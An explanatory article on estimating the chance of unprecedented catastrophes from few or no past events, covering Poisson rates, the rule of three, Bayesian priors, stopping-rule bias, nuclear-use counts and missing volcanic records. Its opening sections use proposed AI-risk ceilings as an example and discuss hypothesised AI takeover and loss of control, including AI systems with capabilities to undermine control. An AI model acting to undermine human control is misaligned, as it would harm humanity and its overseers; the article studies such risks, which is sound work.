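# Estimating the chance of unprecedented catastrophes from very few past disasters

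## What makes an unprecedented catastrophe hard to estimate?

An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster that is larger than any in the historical record or of a kind that has never been recorded. Insurers, nuclear regulators, public-health planners and, more recently, people who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes need to know how likely one is. The usual method is to count past disasters and divide by the number of years. The result depends heavily on luck when there are only two or three disasters to count, and it is zero when there are none, even though such a disaster may still be possible. Statisticians, engineers, earth scientists and philosophers have worked on alternatives.

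A recent proposal for regulating AI shows why someone might need such a number. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for pacing development within the United States. The option it treats as ideal, if regulators could carry it out well, would require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. Existential risk here means the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out.

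The group derives the 1% figure from inputs it warns are highly uncertain. It assumes that companies going at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. It also assumes that regulation could cut this chance to about 40%. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

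Under the proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate a company's risk, and the regulator would average their estimates to judge whether the company was above or below 1% a month. The assessors would have no past AI takeovers to count, and they could not wait for the first. Existing assessments mostly don't give a number. The AI Futures Project notes that a risk report by the evaluation group METR contains no quantitative estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that severe and pervasive misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's intentions) exists in the company's models without the company knowing. A regulator could not tell from that phrase which side of the 1% threshold a company was on.

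### Two meanings of "unprecedented"

Past pandemics provide some data for estimating the chance of one worse than any on record. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses, lists six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, the equivalent of 2 to 6 million people in 2017. The pandemic of 1918 was far worse, and the study cites an insurance-industry model that puts the chance of another on that scale at 0.5% to 1.0% a year. An analyst can use figures like these to draw a curve showing the chance that deaths exceed any given level, then extend it past the worst pandemic on record. The resulting estimate may be badly wrong, since it depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data.

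Loss of control of an AI system would be unprecedented in kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The report describes these scenarios as hypothesised. Experts disagree widely about them, with some finding them implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome. The report also distinguishes these scenarios from misbehaviour by present systems, so everyday incidents do not count as small losses of control.

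*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes work on catastrophic AI risk as often proceeding under "limited empirical precedent". Assessors therefore reason from the conditions that could produce a catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, and how often and why they use them. Bengio and colleagues also consider the settings in which people deploy the systems. Governments can act early and entrench measures that do not work, or wait for conclusive data and leave society exposed, a choice Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

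The two meanings overlap, because a forecaster can often describe a new event broadly enough to include some precedents. When Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its heavy-ion collider, RHIC, some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. No collider had ever done so. But Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, calculated that cosmic rays had already caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei. Whether iron on the Moon is a fair stand-in for gold in a collider is a question for physics, and Jaffe and colleagues rested their case mainly on physical theory. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk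 assessments for global catastrophes*, stressed that a disaster-free count gives an upper bound on the risk but no estimate of it, since the true risk could be anything from that bound down to zero.

### Rates and the cases behind them

The Moon argument illustrates three basic terms. *Exposure* is the number of years, flights, miles or uses in which the event could have happened and been noticed, here 10²⁸ collisions. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, such as high-energy collisions between heavy nuclei. The *base rate* is how often the event occurred in that class, in this case never.

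The *rate* is the average number of events per unit of time or other unit of exposure. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, for example, starts from three influenza pandemics in a century and puts the rate at one every 33 years, or about 0.03 a year. Strictly, three in a hundred years is the base rate, which describes the past. Using it as the rate for the coming decades is an assumption, and so is the choice of which class of events to count. A wider class includes more events, but they resemble the feared one less. A planner who cares only about pandemics on the scale of 1918 would start from the insurers' 0.5% to 1.0% a year, which is several times lower.

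The aviation limit applies to each flight-hour and the proposed AI ceiling applies to each company in each month, so the total danger grows with the number of flights or companies even if they all stay within the limits.

### From a yearly rate to a longer period

A *Poisson process* is a model in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Planners often treat large floods this way. Independence means that a rare flood this year does not make another one soon any less likely, as the US Geological Survey points out.

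In a Poisson process with yearly rate r, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − exp(−rt). We can derive this by dividing the t years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing an event, so the chance that all of them are empty is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices get shorter. For a rate of 1% a year over 50 years, rt is 0.5 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so the chance of at least one event is about 39%.

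*Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency-services office (Cal OES), gives a "100-year" event a 39% chance of happening at least once in 50 years and a 63% chance in 100 years. Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) gives 39.5% for 50 years, which is the answer if each separate year carries exactly a 1% chance. For rare events, the difference is too small to matter. Multiplying 1% by 50 is a worse mistake. The result, 0.5, is the average number of events in 50 years, which is higher than the chance of at least one because some 50-year periods have two or three.

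The same formula works for months and for disasters that can happen only once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the risk of AI catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. Conversely, a 75% chance over 18 months corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, or almost 0.08 a month if the hazard is constant.

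The proposed ceiling looks less strict after this conversion. Three companies each at 1% a month for 18 months reach a total of 0.54, or a chance of about 42%, close to the 40% in the AI Futures Project's example. But the rule is meant to slow development. If the same stretch of development took 30 months, the longest Gan's scenario permits, and all three companies stayed at the ceiling throughout, the total would be 0.9 and the chance about 59%. A monthly limit caps the overall risk only if the number of months is also limited.

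These calculations also assume that the rate stays constant. A process is *stationary* if its rules do not change over time. Rolls of the same die are stationary, but floods on a river are not if a city is paving over the land that drains into it. Every Poisson process is stationary, but some stationary processes are not Poisson because their events are not independent. Earthquakes, for example, set off aftershocks, but the rules connecting them may stay the same for centuries.

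For AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at a constant rate and each causes a loss of random size. The paper itself calls the model simplistic, and the rate seems unlikely to stay constant as AI systems become more capable. Gan's model lets the rate vary. Some danger builds up with every month that a company operates a system of a given capability, and some comes with each advance to a stronger system. The formula still works if rt is replaced by the hazard added up over the whole period, but forecasters can no longer get that total from the average of earlier years.

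### When the rate itself is unknown

The 39% above assumes that the rate is known to be 1% a year, so the only uncertainty is whether the event will happen. With few past events, the rate is uncertain too. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguished these two uncertainties by using "frequency" for how often an event would occur if the same situation could be repeated many times, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst who does not know the frequency can then assign a probability to each value it might have.

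Suppose an analyst thinks a catastrophe's annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. For the coming year, the forecast is practically the same as if the rate were known to be 1%, the average of the two. Over 50 years, the low rate gives a chance of about 5% and the high rate about 61%, so the forecast is 33%, compared with 39% if the rate were known to be 1%.

Whether the analyst knows the rate matters more once an event occurs. If the rate is known, an event this year doesn't change the estimate for next year, just as with the floods. If it isn't, the event is evidence about which rate is the true one, and Bayes' theorem shows how to use that evidence. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, here 50% for each rate. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. For an event in the first year, it is about 0.1%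 under the low rate and 1.9% under the high one. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. An event in the first year raises the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 95%, and the expected rate from 1% a year to about 1.8%. A first year without an event would lower the probability of the high rate only to about 49.5%.

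That example is easy because the two candidate rates and the prior were given. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a more realistic one, the rate at which a turbine at a particular power plant shuts down unexpectedly. Engineers can base the prior on general knowledge of the design and the records of similar plants, and the likelihood on the plant's own record. Someone estimating the chance of AI takeover has a record with no events and no agreed list of similar cases, so the posterior stays close to the prior, which rests on general arguments. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities, but this is more plausible for turbines than for AI takeover.

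They also answered critics of a 1975 reactor safety study who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Their remedy was to add a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and treat it like the rest, using the absence of such accidents in the years of operation so far as evidence. This turns a vague worry into a number that people can dispute. But it does not supply the prior, and when the count is zero, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

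A record of only a few disasters can mislead in several ways. It may contain too few events to show the true rate. If pandemics occurred at a true rate of 0.03 a year, about one century in five would have one pandemic or none. Other events may be missing because nobody wrote them down, and the worst recorded case may be far less severe than the worst possible one. Independent events sometimes cluster or leave long gaps by chance, and people mistake these patterns for changes in the danger. The record also cannot include a catastrophe that left no survivors, because survivors wrote all of it. Finally, the world may have changed, so that safe years with weaker AI systems were years of exposure to a different hazard from the one stronger systems would bring.

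## What do zero, one or two past events show about how often to expect another?

Suppose a hazard has caused no disaster in 80 years of complete records, and its disasters follow a Poisson process with an unknown yearly rate r. The probability of t years without a disaster is then exp(−rt). At a rate of 10% a year, only about one 80-year period in 3,000 would have no disaster. At 1% a year, 45% of such periods would have none, at 0.1% about 92%, and at 0.001% more than 99.9%. So 80 years without a disaster are strong evidence against a rate of 10%, but they hardly help to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

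### The rule of three

To get an upper limit from the likelihood, a statistician can find the rate at which a clear record would have only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/t, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 80 clear years, the limit is 3.7% a year. For n separate trials, such as operations, it is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

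The rule also means that confirming a very low risk takes a long record without a disaster. To show from its record alone that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, the industry would need 3 billion flight-hours without one. To show that it was under the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of 1% a month, an AI company would need 300 months, or 25 years, without a disaster, and its systems would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. The rule also works only if someone could have recorded a disaster had one happened, which may not be true of humanity's own record of survival.

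Like the bound from cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon, the 3.7% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. The rate that best fits a clear record is zero, while at a rate of 3.7% a clear record would have only a one-in-twenty chance. In frequentist statistics, which treats probability as long-run frequency, the "95%" means that limits calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, not that this particular hazard has a 95% probability of a rate below 3.7%. Using 3.7% as a forecast would give an 85% chance of disaster in the next 50 years, from a record without any. Three is also not a safe limit on the number of events in the next 80 years, because if the rate were 3.7%, more than three would occur about a third of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise this way of extending the rule in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*.

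Using the bound isn't always cautious, either, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey really had the disorder comes out below 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it is about 5%.

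Combining bounds also compounds their pessimism, as Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. If ten independent hazards have each gone the same 80 years without an event, adding their bounds gives 37% a year for the total. Counting the ten together, there are still 80 years without an event, which gives a bound of only 3.7% a year on the total.

Quigley and colleagues instead propose a single estimate, 2/(5n) after n trials without an event, chosen to minimise the largest expected error. For 80 years without an event, it is 0.5%. This estimate can reassure people too soon. In one of their examples, about 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its treatment sees none in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But if the hospital's risk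 were still 1%, it would have about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients.

### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

A Bayesian estimates the yearly chance of an event from a clear record, one with no events, by adding a prior. The *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, uses a uniform prior, in which every value of the yearly chance p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Under that prior, the chance of n clear years in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 clear years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next year is also clear, so the chance of an event is 1/(n + 2). After 80 clear years, that is 1/82, or 1.2% a year. If k of the n years had an event, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if the analyst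 had seen one year with an event and one clear year before the record began.

The *Jeffreys prior* is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it puts more weight than Laplace's on values of p near 0 and 1. Its main attraction is that the same rule for choosing a prior leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works with p or with a transformation of it, such as its logarithm. The estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which after 80 years without an event is 0.5/81, or 0.6%.

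With Laplace's prior, the chance that the next 50 years are also clear is 81/131, so the chance of at least one event is about 38%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 22%. Treating 1.2% and 0.6% as known annual rates would give 46% and 27%, which are too high, as in the earlier example with two candidate rates.

With no events on record, the two priors' estimates for the coming year differ by a factor of two. Both use the same record and likelihood, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. The ratio would be about the same after 800 years without an event, when the estimates would be 0.12% and 0.06%, but it shrinks as events occur. With one event in 80 years, Laplace's rule gives 2.4% and the Jeffreys prior 1.9%. With two events they give 3.7% and 3.1%, and with ten, 13.4% and 13.0%.

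### One event or two

A record with at least one event gives a lower limit on the rate as well as an upper one. The usual "exact" 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For a record with one event, the lower limit is the expected number of events that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more, and the upper limit is the number that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives 0.025 to 5.6 expected events after one event and 0.24 to 7.2 after two. Over an 80-year record, that means 0.03% to 7% a year after one event and 0.3% to 9% after two. For a record with no events, the upper limit is 3.7 expected events. The rule of three gives a lower figure, 3, because it allows the full 5% chance of error on one side.

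After one event, the highest rate in the interval is about 220 times the lowest, and after two events about 30 times. The exact intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be, because they contain the true rate more than 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. McMaster University also lists an approximate interval, which for one event runs from 0.18 to 5.7. Its upper limit is close to the exact one, but its lower limit is about seven times as high, so a single event is weak evidence about how low the rate might be.

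Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a barrier would prevent a disaster that costs 100 times the barrier's yearly cost. The barrier is worth building if the disaster's rate is above 1% a year. One or two events in 80 years can't show whether it is, because 1% is well inside both intervals. If the disaster cost 10,000 times the barrier's yearly cost, the break-even rate would be 0.01%, and even the lowest rate in the one-event interval would justify building. If it cost only ten times as much, the break-even rate would be 10%, above both intervals, and the barrier would not be worth building. With no past events, the interval's lower limit is zero, so the record alone can show that a barrier costs too much but can't show that it is worth building.

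### Can ignorance have a prior?

Frequentists object that estimates such as 1.2% and 0.6% rest on assumptions nobody can check, and that ignorance doesn't determine which assumption to make. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) compares three priors proposed for someone who knows nothing about p. Laplace's prior is flat in p, the Haldane prior is flat in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Jeffreys prior is flat in another transformation of p. Someone who knows nothing about p also knows nothing about its log-odds, but no prior can be flat in both. The Haldane prior gives the estimate k/n, which is again zero when no events have occurred.

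Laplace's prior also gives even odds, before any evidence, that the disaster strikes in more than half of all years, which few people would accept. Its estimates also depend on how the analyst groups hazards. For ten hazards with 80 years each without a disaster, the rule of succession gives a total of about 12% a year if applied to each hazard separately, but 1.2% if applied to all ten as a single class.

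Bayesians reply that frequentists haven't escaped the problem. Someone deciding whether to build a barrier needs a probability of disaster, not just an upper bound. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution for zero counts in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods. People also easily misread the rule of three as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Tuyl and colleagues showed that, among the common ignorance priors, only Laplace's and one named after Zellner agree with the rule. Anyone who misreads it this way is therefore relying on a prior they didn't choose. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit after 80 years without an event would be about 2.4%, not 3.7%.

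Winkler and colleagues agree with the critics that no analysis of a record with no events is objective when the standard ignorance priors disagree so much. They recommend using what the analyst already knows. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging, without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so they choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is below five times that. After including the data from the 167 patients, they estimate a rate of 0.022%.

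This drop is surprisingly large, given how slight the evidence of an improvement is. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients had a reaction. The drop comes from the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to their two judgments. The curve belongs to the beta family, as do the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, and puts half its probability on reaction rates below about 1.4 in a billion, which neither judgment implies. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) describes the general problem: a beta prior with a very small mean can concentrate near zero instead of around that mean. Its intervals can then perform badly even when the mean is exactly right. An analyst who uses expert knowledge needs to check what the whole prior implies, especially at the low end.

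Some experts may think the disaster cannot happen. Laplace's prior gives that possibility zero probability, since it makes a disaster certain eventually, however long the record stays clear. Jeffreys suggested setting aside equal shares of the prior for "never" and "always". This proposal is separate from the Jeffreys prior described above. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) calls the idea ingenious but ad hoc, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) calls the size of the share a crucial question. The table shows why the size matters.

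| Prior | Chance in the next year, after 80 clear years | Chance in the next 50 years, after 80 clear years | Chance in the next year, after a first event in year 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.2% | 38% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 22% | 1.8% |
| Laplace, with 1% set aside for "never" and 1% for "always" | 0.7% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Laplace, with 25% set aside for "never" and 25% for "always" | 0.03% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

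After 80 years without an event, the highest of the four estimates for the next year is about 40 times the lowest. One event rules out the possibility that it could never happen and brings all four estimates to within about a third of one another. It doubles the estimate under Laplace's prior, triples it under the Jeffreys prior, and multiplies it by about 80 for someone who began with a 25% chance that the event could never happen. Two people can therefore change their estimates by very different amounts after the same first disaster without either making a mistake.

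One response to the dispute is to report results for a range of priors and see whether the decision changes. After 80 years without an event, a barrier with a break-even rate of 1% a year is worth building under Laplace's prior but not under the other three, so the decision depends on which prior is used, and the record can't settle that. If the break-even rate is 5%, the barrier isn't worth building under any of the four, so the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision.

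Knowing how a disaster would happen can narrow the range of estimates. Suppose a dam fails only if an extreme flood arrives and the spillway gates jam. Engineers can estimate how often each happens from its own, larger record. If the flood comes once in 50 years and the gates jam once in 100 attempts, the dam should fail about once in 5,000 years, provided that the flood doesn't make a jam more likely. The dam's own record provides little check on this figure, since a dam with that failure rate has a 98% chance of getting through 80 years without failing. For new technologies, whose mechanisms people understand less well, some forecasters base the prior on past inventions.

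### When a disaster prompts the analysis

The intervals and the Jeffreys estimates above assume that someone chose the observation period in advance. But people often commission a study because a disaster has just happened, so the disaster determines when the record ends. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, explain the bias this causes. If observers watch for a set number of years, the number of events divided by the number of years is correct on average. If they stop at the first event, after N years, the same calculation gives 1/N, which is too high on average. Its average is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), where p is the true yearly chance, so when p is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%. Much of the excess comes from disasters that happen to strike early. For example, one in the second year gives an estimate of 50%.

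If observers were always going to stop at the first disaster, it is better to estimate the rate from the length of the wait. Leaving out the disaster doesn't solve the problem, because the count would then always be zero. Suppose the first disaster comes after 80 years. The upper limit is the rate at which a wait of at least 80 years would have a 2.5% chance, which is 4.6% a year. For one event in a preset period of 80 years, the upper limit is 7%. The two-sided upper limit for 80 years without a disaster is also 4.6%, so the disaster adds a lower limit of 0.03% without raising the upper limit.

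Barlow and colleagues apply a related correction to the River Lune in northern England. In December 2015 its flow reached 1,740 cubic metres a second, the highest on record for any UK river. Using data up to 2014, the standard method estimated that a flow that large would occur less than once in 1,000 years. Adding 2015 changed the estimate to roughly once in 200 years. The correction takes as given that the last flow was high enough to trigger a study and that earlier flows were not. It then uses only how large each flow was within those limits. The resulting estimate of the size of a 200-year flood is only slightly above the estimates from before 2015. The method works because floods vary in size, so their sizes still provide information after the correction, whereas a bare count of disasters would provide none.

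Many Bayesians think the stopping rule shouldn't matter. The likelihood of 80 clear years followed by a disaster is p(1 − p)⁸⁰ whether observers had planned to stop that year or at the first event, so the same prior leads to the same posterior. The Jeffreys prior is an exception because it depends on how the data are gathered. *Des specificites de l'approche bayesienne et de ses justifications en statistique inferentielle* (2014) gives the Jeffreys prior for sampling that continues until a set number of events. If the first disaster comes in year 81, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.8% a year for observers who had planned to watch for 81 years and 1.2% for those who had planned to stop at the first disaster.

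The Bayesian argument also assumes that observers were already watching this hazard. If they chose it from many because it had just caused a disaster, the likelihood has to account for that choice. *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) examines this problem in studies done soon after a heatwave or flood that could have struck any of several places. If 20 independent rivers each have a 1% yearly chance of an extreme flood, at least one will have such a flood in about 18% of years. An analyst who then studies only the river that flooded will tend to overestimate its risk.

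## Which past events belong in the count, and which are missing?

A count such as "two disasters in 80 years" depends on judgments about what counts as a disaster, when one could have happened, and whether the record includes them all. A few doubtful cases hardly affect a rate estimated from thousands of events, but when there are only one or two events, reclassifying a single case can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

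### Narrow and broad classes

Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class an analyst chooses. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is most obvious for frequentists, who need a class in which to measure frequencies, but Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that rival views of probability have versions of it. Bayesians, for instance, often need a reference class to choose a prior. Winkler and colleagues based their prior for the new contrast agent on patients who had received the old one, and a wider class of injected drugs might have given a different prior.

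A narrow class of past events resembles the case in question more closely, but a broad class has more events. Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 5% chance of leading to war, and there have been 20 of them. There have also been 300 crises of all kinds, whose average chance of leading to war is 1%. An estimate from the 20 similar crises will typically miss the true 5% by about 5 percentage points, and there is a 36% chance that it will be zero. An estimate from all 300 will typically miss by about 4 points. The broad class does slightly better here, but its estimate is nearly always far too low, and adding more crises of the same mixture would not correct this.

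Narrowing the class until it fits the case perfectly doesn't solve the problem of which events to count. *The Specific Evidence Rule* points out that a class with only one member is no longer general. If that member is next year's crisis, the class has no past record. Statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, but they can't solve it for a single case. A car insurer can check its forecasts against the claims of young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, but someone forecasting a nuclear war has no comparable set of outcomes to check against.

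### Counting the use of nuclear weapons

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count this as one nuclear war in 72 years, or 1.4% a year, but explain why they don't trust the figure. Scoblic and Mandel, writing for CNN (2022), don't classify the 1945 bombings as a nuclear war, and put the base rate at zero because they say nobody has ever fought one.

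The two bombings were not independent. They came three days apart, in the same war, under an order the US military had issued before the first. If nuclear attacks were a Poisson process with a rate of two in 82 years, the chance of a second attack within three days of the first would be about 1 in 5,000. Counting the bombings as two events would double the estimated rate and raise the lower end of the 95% interval about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3% a year. The second bombing is evidence about how many nuclear weapons a country might use once it starts, but it adds almost no evidence about how often countries start using them.

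Whether 1945 belongs in the count is harder to settle. Baum and colleagues note that nuclear weapons were invented during the war, which can't happen again, and that only one country had them. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thinks that fear of retaliation probably makes leaders more reluctant to use them today. These are good reasons to give 1945 less weight. But every war is unusual in some way, so analysts who exclude each event for being unusual will always get a count of zero.

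Years are also a crude measure of exposure, since a calm year counts as much as 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. An alternative is to count crises. A dataset by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001, none of which led to nuclear use. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev dispute some of the entries in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). For example, the dataset treats Israel as a nuclear power in the Six-Day War of 1967, although it had no confirmed usable weapon, and France as one in 1961, when it had no arsenal.

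The dataset also divides the 20 crises into 26 pairs of opponents and lists each pair twice, once from each side. Kroenig, who was studying which side wins, grouped the entries to allow for the duplication. Treating the 52 entries as independent trials would give a 95% upper limit of 5.6% on the chance of nuclear use per crisis, compared with 14% from the 20 crises. Counting each crisis more than once makes the record of restraint look longer, which is the opposite of the error introduced by counting the two bombs separately and making nuclear use look more frequent than it was.

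Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analysed a broader class of events in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, covering all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019, including local disputes between minor powers. The table compares these counts using the Jeffreys estimate, which is above zero even when the count is zero.

| What the analyst counts | Events | Exposure | Base rate | Jeffreys estimate |
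|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped in war, 1945–2026, as if independent | 2 | 82 years | 2.4% a year | 3.0% a year |
| Wars with nuclear use, 1945–2026 | 1 | 82 years | 1.2% a year | 1.8% a year |
| Wars with nuclear use, 1946–2026 | 0 | 81 years | 0 | 0.6% a year |
| Crises between nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 | 0 | 20 crises | 0 | 2.4% per crisis |
| International crises of all kinds, 1963–2019 | 0 | 300 crises | 0 | 0.2% per crisis |

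The last two rows differ by a factor of 14, but both come to about 0.9% for an average year because the broad list has many more crises per year. Counting the same years instead of crises would have given nearly the same forecast for an average year. The switch to crises matters to someone who expects more crises than usual, or who is in the middle of one and has to decide which list it belongs to.

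Even the 20 nuclear crises are a mixed group. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) classifies crises by whether either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control the escalation. Nuclear use is least likely when neither side has much to gain from going first and leaders are in control, as in the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. It is most likely when at least one side has much to gain from going first and leaders are not in control, as in a potential crisis between the United States and North Korea. Leaders should be more willing to enter the safer kind, so lists of past crises probably include many of them. The average risk across past crises would then be too low for the most dangerous kind, which may have few past cases or none.

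Fixing the definition before counting leaves analysts less room to pick a convenient answer, although anyone choosing a definition today already knows about 1945 and so knows what count it will give. Carnegie Endowment researchers set a definition of nuclear use for workshops in which 36 experts estimated the chances of escalation. They included any detonation outside a country's own territory, because they saw no clear way to tell a test from a demonstration or an attack. They concede that this puts a Russian test above the Kara Sea in the same category as a strike on Kyiv. Under their definition, Britain's 1950s tests in Australia would also count. A fixed definition makes estimates comparable, but it may not match the event people fear.

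Another remedy is to report results for several classes, as in the table. This shows how much the choice of class matters, but not which class to use. The classes cover much of the same history, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. Rethink Priorities combined the historical rate with expert surveys and forecasts to get 1.1% a year, and warned that the figure was deceptively precise. Forecasters who know the same history can still disagree widely. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their highest estimate was about 4 million times the lowest.

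### Eruptions missing from the record

Geologists have certainly missed some volcanic eruptions, though historians are unlikely to have missed a nuclear attack. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimated how often "super-eruptions" occur. These are eruptions of at least magnitude 8, which throw out a trillion tonnes of material or more. An eruption one magnitude lower throws out a tenth as much.

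Rougier and colleagues' database contains 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. The number per millennium falls going back in time, whereas a constant eruption rate and complete records would give roughly the same number in each. How soon the numbers fall depends on the size of the eruption. Rougier and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to missing records, not to a quieter past. For each size range below magnitude 7.5, they judged from a graph when the record became practically complete and dropped everything earlier. This discarded most of the data, but including the earlier years would have made eruptions look too rare, since an eruption could have happened then without anyone finding a trace of it.

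The largest eruptions are too rare for this, so Rougier and colleagues kept the whole 100,000 years and allowed for gaps. The database has four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5. The rates for smaller eruptions fall smoothly with size, and continuing that pattern suggests about 12, so as many as eight may be missing. The final model treats the recorded number as a minimum and allows for the possibility that geologists mistakenly placed up to two eruptions in the size range below. It then fits a smooth curve to all the sizes, so the better-recorded smaller eruptions help determine the rate of the largest.

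The resulting return period, or average wait, for a super-eruption is 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer had estimated 45,000 to 714,000 years, using 42 super-eruptions from the last 36 million years. Over such a long time, erosion and burial destroy much of the evidence, and the rate itself may change. At the new rate, the chance of at least one super-eruption in a century is about 0.6%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%, compared with the older range of 0.01% to 0.2%.

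Correcting the record can also make disasters look less frequent. Three earlier studies had estimated a return period of about 400 years for eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, while Rougier and colleagues estimated 1,200. They suspect that part of the difference comes from rounding. Volcanologists often round magnitudes to the nearest whole number, so an eruption of 6.8 may enter the database as a 7. There are more eruptions just below 7 than just above it, so rounding moves more into the class than out of it. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped eruptions from 6.5 to 7.5 instead of from 7 to 8.

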